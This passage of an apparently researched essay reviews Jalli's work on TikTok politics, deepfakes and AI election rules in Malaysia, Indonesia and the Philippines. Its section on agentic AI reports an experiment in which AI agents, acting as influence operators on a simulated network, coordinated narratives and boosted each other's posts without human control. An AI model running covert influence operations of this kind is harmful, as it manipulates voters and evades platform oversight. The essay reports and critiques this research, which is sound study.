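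She proposes limits on governments as well as platforms. In her view, any restriction should be lawful, necessary and proportionate, which a nationwide ban on live video rarely is. Authorities could instead ask platforms to keep special channels open for verified reporting and emergency messages. Companies should publish more detail about government requests, so that the public can see which ones are political and how the company responded. In *Viral Justice* (2025), she studied young activists who use TikTok to promote social causes, which gives her another reason to oppose blanket restrictions.

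These are good principles, but the government holds most of the power. According to the Human Rights Foundation's statement *APAC (Indonesia)*, TikTok first declined to give the authorities complete data on user activity during the protests. Indonesia then suspended TikTok's licence, and lifted the suspension after the company handed over data on live broadcasts. Indonesians could have learned about the demand from a transparency report, but the report would not have helped TikTok refuse it. Jalli's 2024 proposals have the same weakness. She would let regulators fine platforms, but she does not propose an independent body to stop regulators from abusing that power, and such oversight may be the hardest part to get right in Malaysia and Indonesia.

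### Likeable candidates

In April 2023 Jalli warned that TikTok's weak moderation would let ethnoreligious propaganda spread before Indonesia's 2024 presidential election. Coconuts republished one example, a year-old post claiming that the "American Jewish CIA" had already chosen a puppet president. Her later study of the campaign instead examined cheerful videos of a former general dancing.

She wrote *How TikTok’s Visual Politics Shaped Indonesia’s 2024 Election* for Fulcrum with Ika Ningtyas, a fact-checker at Tempo, and the media scholar Yearry Panji Setianto. They describe how Prabowo Subianto, whom activists had long accused of human rights abuses, came to be seen as *gemoy*, or cute. His team posted clips of him dancing and playing with his cat. Supporters made their own pictures with an AI selfie app, which was used over 2.5 million times in six weeks and collected their contact details.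 TikTok suited the campaign because it promotes videos that get a strong response, even if the accounts that post them have few followers.

Jalli and her co-authors worry that such material crowds out discussion of policy and of a candidate's past. They ask campaigns to disclose how they use algorithms and AI, and they call for media literacy lessons and better political education. Very little of the material they describe would break a rule against hate speech or disinformation, so the remedies in her 2024 paper would barely affect it.

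They are less convincing on how much TikTok achieved. In a survey a month before the vote, 60% of Indonesians had heard of the *gemoy* campaign, and over 70% of those liked it, according to Inside Indonesia's *The great rebrand*. But Prabowo was already well ahead, and Sastramidjaja and Alauddin report in *Strategies of seduction on social media* that polls put him at around 40% before the campaign began and over 50% by February. He also had the support of Joko Widodo, the outgoing president, whose son was his running mate. TikTok may have helped Prabowo increase his lead, but the paper cannot separate TikTok's effect from Widodo's.

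The online campaign also had a gentler side. Jalli contributed a chapter, "Scroll, Taps and Votes", to ISEAS's *Malaysia’s 2022 General Election* (2026), a 21-chapter book by academics and politicians. In their introduction, Lee and Hutchinson draw on it to discuss TikTok's potential to reach young voters and the image of "Abah", or father, that Muhyiddin had cultivated as prime minister during the pandemic. His coalition rose from 40 seats to 74. Lee and Hutchinson also mention the coalition's record on COVID-19 aid and the religious credentials of PAS, either of which could have won votes without TikTok.

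## AI in elections and how she would regulate it

People made the hateful TikTok videos of GE15, and Jalli writes in Fulcrum's *Two Anwars on the Ballot?* (2026) that there is no evidence that generative AI drove them. She was warning about AI a year after that election, as Indonesia prepared for its presidential election on 14 February 2024.

### Indonesia's 2024 election

In November 2023 Jalli published *Artificial Intelligence, Disinformation, and the 2024 Indonesian Elections* in The Diplomat, an online magazine about Asian affairs. She later cited the article when discussing the danger of micro-targeting, the use of voter data to aim different messages at small groups. The Jakarta Post (2023) reported that Indonesia's election commission had already declared AI beyond its remit.

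Several deepfakes went viral during the campaign. A deepfake is synthetic audio, image or video that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. One showed the former dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, urging Indonesians to vote for Golkar, the party he founded. A Golkar politician had posted it, according to BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign*. Others showed candidates speaking Arabic. Jalli told a podcast by The Conversation that even crude fakes could influence politics, since voters in a Muslim-majority country may think better of a candidate who speaks fluent Arabic. Fact-checkers had told her they couldn't keep up, because millions of people saw a fake before anyone could debunk it.

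Jalli made a broader case in *AI and Elections* (2024), a commentary written with Karryl Sagun-Trajano, a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, and published by RSIS. It came out two days after the vote but contains no results from it, so it is a forecast. They expected a surge in disinformation and pointed to a robocall that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and discouraged Americans from voting in the New Hampshire primary. They write that such tactics have "demonstrably" shifted attitudes and turnout in the United States, a claim researchers still dispute. They recommend detection tools that draw on local information, and public AI training in places such as libraries. They reject the idea that only poor or badly educated voters fall for fakes, since cloned voices have fooled chief executives too.

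After the vote, Jalli had better evidence from a face-to-face survey that ISEAS conducted with the pollster Lembaga Survei Indonesia. She and Maria Monica Wihardja, who helps run the media programme at ISEAS, discuss it in Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Interviewers played deepfakes to all respondents. Before the interview, 19% had seen a video of Prabowo Subianto giving a speech in Arabic, and 28% believed he had really given it. Twenty-three percent had already heard an audio clip in which the party chairman Surya Paloh appeared to scold another candidate, Anies Baswedan, and 18% believed it was real. A deepfake speech by the late Suharto convinced 14.5%.

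Most respondents saw the video only when an interviewer played it, so the 28% overstates how many it fooled during the campaign. If respondents who already knew the video were equally likely to believe it, the campaign figure was about 5%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since people were more likely to see and believe fakes that suited their preferred candidate. Jalli and Wihardja infer that deepfakes could polarise voters further. But a fake that mostly convinces a candidate's own supporters will not win many new votes, and they accept that the effect on the result is uncertain.

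They find it even harder to judge the effect of the AI cartoons that promoted Prabowo's *gemoy* image. AI companies' policies against electoral uses did not prevent the cartoons, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI in Context*. Jalli and Wihardja want compulsory labels on AI-generated political content, rules for those who create and spread it, and access to the platforms' data for researchers. Labels would have done little about the cartoons, which were clearly not photographs. Access to data seems more useful because researchers could find out who saw which content.

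They also predicted that campaigns would use chatbots to talk with voters one to one, adapt to each voter's personality and collect information in return.

### Was AI disinformation already widespread?

Jalli and Khairy Jamaluddin published *Fortifying the Ballot* that September. They write in the summary that AI has raised the spread of disinformation to "unprecedented levels", but later in the paper they find "no strong indication" that campaigns were using AI widely. In August, Jalli had presented her research on Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines at a seminar in Singapore. She said AI-related misinformation was an emerging but not yet dominant problem, according to ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute's *Hybrid Seminar on “Disinformation and Misinformation in Election Campaigns in Southeast Asia”* (2024).

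The claims are consistent only if the first is about what the technology can do. Anyone could make a convincing fake cheaply in 2024, whether or not parties had started to. But the summary is about how far disinformation had spread, which researchers could measure, and Jalli and Jamaluddin don't measure it. They rely largely on fact-checkers in Indonesia and the Philippines, who feared that AI content would overwhelm them. Jalli's statement at the seminar is a better guide to the situation that year than the summary.

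Masato Kajimoto, a journalism professor at the University of Hong Kong who also spoke at the seminar, questioned how much, if at all, false content affects events. He argued that researchers should look at the polarisation and prejudice that lead people to believe it.

AI fakes have become more common since then. Jalli cites nearly 300 AI-generated YouTube videos with invented stories about Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and deepfakes of Anwar and Malaysia's king, Sultan Ibrahim. She also notes that Malaysians' losses to online scams rose from 1.57 billion ringgit in 2024 to 2.97 billion in 2025, though she acknowledges that the figures do not show how much of this involved deepfakes. Her judgements about AI propaganda are more cautious. In 2025 she described AI propaganda about the South China Sea as "still emerging", and in 2026 she wrote that there was limited evidence of propaganda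 by autonomous AI in the region. She does not estimate AI's share of political disinformation, and she gives no evidence more recent than the Indonesian survey of how many voters believe it.

### Fact-checkers, data rules and faster remedies

Some proposals in *Fortifying the Ballot* do not depend on AI being widespread. Malaysia's leading fact-checking services, Sebenarnya.my and MyCheck, told Jalli and Jamaluddin that they do not check political content. JomCheck, an alliance of academics, media and civil society groups, checked claims during GE15, but it relies on grants and struggled to attract attention. One of its main founders is a public university, whose staff are not allowed to make public statements that could embarrass the government. Jalli and Jamaluddin therefore want an independent body that works all year and checks candidates' statements as well as social media posts.

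The gap is real, but independence would be hard to achieve. They want the body to have no ties to the state but also to work with the Election Commission, which is a state institution. One unsupported claim they mention is that "ghost voters" corrupt Malaysian elections, and a fact-checker that works with the Commission would struggle to persuade anyone who already suspects the Commission of cheating. They also don't explain who would pay for the body.

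Jalli and Jamaluddin also want grants for Malaysian start-ups to build language models that understand local languages and dialects. Fact-checkers elsewhere already use AI to transcribe, translate and search, though the two accept that people must still decide which sources to trust. This modest plan addresses the weakness in local languages that Jalli had criticised in the platforms' moderation.

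During campaigns, the Election Commission would give parties strict instructions on AI and limit their use of personal data to target voters. Parties that broke these limits would face fines of up to 1 million ringgit, up to three years in prison, or both under the Personal Data Protection Act. However, that law governs personal data in commercial transactions, so Parliament might have to amend it before anyone could use it against a party that profiles voters.

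Jalli and Jamaluddin propose teaching media literacy from primary school to university, and in community centres for older people. Benjamin Loh, another ISEAS fellow, told the August seminar that Malaysians' media literacy was better than people often assume, but that low political literacy remained a problem. Civics lessons might therefore help as much as training in checking sources.

Faster legal remedies are the riskiest proposal. Jalli and Jamaluddin say the authorities are too slow to apply existing laws, including the Sedition Act, to political falsehoods. They cite a defamation case between a former health minister and Najib Razak that began in 2021 and was due for trial only in June 2024. Meta, however, quickly restored Anwar's posts about the assassinated Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in August 2024, after Malaysian officials met its representatives. They take this as proof that a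 rapid response is possible. But Meta acted under government pressure, and a year later Jalli criticised TikTok for giving in too readily to officials in Indonesia.

Jalli's best argument for caution is her account in *AI, disinformation, and democracy in Malaysia* (2025) of how broadly worded laws have threatened free expression. The older laws that still worry her include the Sedition Act, the Defamation Act and the Communications and Multimedia Act, though she and Jamaluddin had complained that all three were slow. Faster enforcement of the Sedition Act would also silence critics more quickly. Jalli and Jamaluddin ask that moderation rules target only specific harms "as defined by established laws", but this offers little protection when those laws are vague.

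In the 2025 paper she recommends consolidating existing laws and criticises the overlapping responsibilities of the agencies that enforce them. Consolidation would be a better starting point than new penalties. Her proposals for disclosure and fact-checking are also safer for free expression, since politicians can still speak if they have to label a video or if a fact-checker contradicts them.

### Propaganda for profit and AI agents

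Jalli found more examples of AI propaganda in the dispute between China and the Philippines. In July 2024, a deepfake of President Ferdinand Marcos Jr appeared to show him ordering an attack on China. His communications office quickly identified it as fake, and investigators later blamed foreign actors. Jalli and Angel Martinez, a writer in Manila, describe the case in Fulcrum's *Artificial Intelligence is Intensifying South China Sea Disputes in the Philippines* (2025).

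They also studied PH TV, a YouTube channel that uses AI and ordinary editing to depict American military action in the disputed waters. In then unpublished research, they found that many commenters believed the videos were real. Comments are a poor guide to what the whole audience believes, since viewers who recognise a fabrication may leave without commenting. Jalli and Martinez think the channel is either sponsored by China or run by someone exploiting the dispute for attention. The second seems more likely, because the commenters were strongly hostile to China and favoured American intervention.

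Money was a motive elsewhere. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the news agency AFP had uncovered dozens of Facebook and YouTube channels that sent readers to a bogus news site, which appeared to use AI to produce false stories for advertising revenue. Each article earned between 20 and 70 US dollars, and the network had over 10 million followers. Some of its pages used only manipulated old footage of military exercises, which propagandists could make long before AI.

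PH TV also casts doubt on Jalli's labelling proposals. Its videos carried a disclaimer calling them "entertainment", but many commenters believed them. A clear statement on the video itself that the scene was AI-generated might work better, but the case is a reason to test labels before relying on them.

In 2026 Jalli turned to agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as running an account or answering voters, with little human direction. In Fulcrum's *Agentic AI on Social Media Platforms in Southeast Asia*, she and Wihardja argue that such systems could take over the coordination of influence operations, which people still manage or supervise. Their main evidence is an experiment at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, in which researchers assigned simple AI agents to act as influence operators on a simulated network resembling Twitter.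 The agents promoted shared narratives and amplified one another without human control, and in one run an agent explicitly reasoned about boosting its teammates' posts.

Jalli and Wihardja conclude that AI agents can wage information warfare against a state or an election with little or no human involvement. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that agents can coordinate, but it cannot show that they would escape detection on a real platform or persuade real voters. The concern is still reasonable. *Why Agentic AI Social Networks are a Southeast Asian Concern* (Trajano and Cayabyab, 2026) raised similar risks after Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

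Jalli and Wihardja want regulators to require tests of how groups of AI agents behave together, and they want platforms to update detection tools designed for individual accounts or fixed networks. They propose a network for ASEAN countries to report incidents to one another, and a right for users to know when they are dealing with AI. They also say regulators should focus less on content and more on the business models and designs that reward harmful content. This approach suits Jalli's concerns about free expression better than stricter penalties for false statements, because it gives officials less reason to judge individual posts.

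### The prime minister's digital double

On 18 July 2026, Anwar launched PMX AI, the chatbot that Jalli and Wihardja had predicted. It is a digital double that looks and sounds like him. "PMX" is a nickname for Malaysia's tenth prime minister. The Malaysian company Zetrix AI built the chatbot as an initiative of Anwar's party, Parti Keadilan Rakyat (PKR), and trained it on his speeches, writings and policy record. It was meant to answer the public's questions in English and Malay and help with tasks such as renewing licences and finding work, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia PM Anwar to debut an AI double* (2026). People would reach it through WhatsApp. Zetrix also said that it would gather voters' views, according to CNA's *Meet PMX.AI* (2026).

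Jalli worries that PMX AI blurs the line between public service and party campaigning. Someone who asks for help with a licence is using a party's tool, and may tell the party what they think of the government. She also fears that others could misuse the same technology. Malaysian campaigns last about two weeks, which leaves little time to correct a fake, and propagandists can now produce material in Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and English without a separate team for each.

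PMX AI has had little time to influence anyone. It was inaccessible a day after its launch, as odd answers circulated online, according to SoyaCincau's *PMX AI goes offline amid viral chatbot responses* (2026). Kamarulzaman and Morden (2026), in *Error 404*, reported on 21 September that it was still offline and that there were questions about the agreement between Zetrix and PKR. Jalli describes it as a working service and does not mention the shutdown. Her argument about the missing rules still holds, since any party could launch a similar service.

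Malaysia already has laws against some harmful uses of AI. The authorities can act against unlawful posts under the Online Safety Act 2025 and the Communications and Multimedia Act, but only after the posts appear. The Cybercrime Bill 2026 covers offences involving deepfakes, but prosecutors would have to prove intent. Jalli points out that neither the laws nor the bill settles whether a party may circulate an AI video of its own leader, or who decides whether a viral clip is misleading voters in the 48 hours before polling.

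Jalli wants the Election Commission and the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) to require parties to disclose AI-generated or AI-altered campaign material. Memes, parody and routine edits would be exempt. A public channel would let voters and parties report suspected deepfakes and preserve the evidence. The two commissions would then work with platforms, fact-checkers and parties to trace a clip's origin, label it or issue a correction. She also suggests extending the Election Offences Act 1954 to cover malicious impersonation with AI. Her model is the Philippines, where the election commission required such disclosure for the 2025 elections. She admits that enforcement there was imperfect and that civil society groups had concerns about free speech.

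The disclosure rule is sensible, and it would cover PMX AI without banning it. The emergency procedure needs more work, because the MCMC answers to the communications minister, and a government seeking re-election would therefore have influence over decisions about its opponents' videos. Jalli does not propose an independent referee or a quick appeal. Splitting the job between two commissions could also recreate the overlapping responsibilities she criticised in 2025. She also leaves out the limits on voter data that she and Jamaluddin had proposed, although a chatbot that collects voters' opinions is the clearest case for them.

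### The AI Governance Bill and GE16

Jalli feared that GE16 would arrive before Malaysia had tested its new AI rules. In November 2025 the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, called the AI Governance Bill nearly complete. But it was still at the pre-drafting stage when public consultation began in July 2026, and he now expects to table it in early 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). He has described it as a preventive layer on top of existing laws against abuses such as deepfakes, according to The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026). On 24 November he told parliament that the bill would also set up a system for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026).

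The election has not come as early as she thought possible. In September, Teoh's *Malaysia GE16* (2026) reported that UMNO and PAS wanted a vote as soon as November, while Anwar was likely to wait until late 2027. On 25 November, Anwar suggested it could take place before or after National Day, 31 August 2027 (The Star, *GE16 likely 'before or after' National Day 2027, says PM Anwar*, 2026). The legal deadline is February 2028.

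Malaysia could have an AI law before GE16 if Parliament passes the bill promptly, though officials might have only months to implement it. Jalli's objection that a general AI law is no substitute for election rules would still apply. The extra time makes her narrower proposals more feasible, including the changes to the Election Offences Act, which Parliament could debate alongside the bill.
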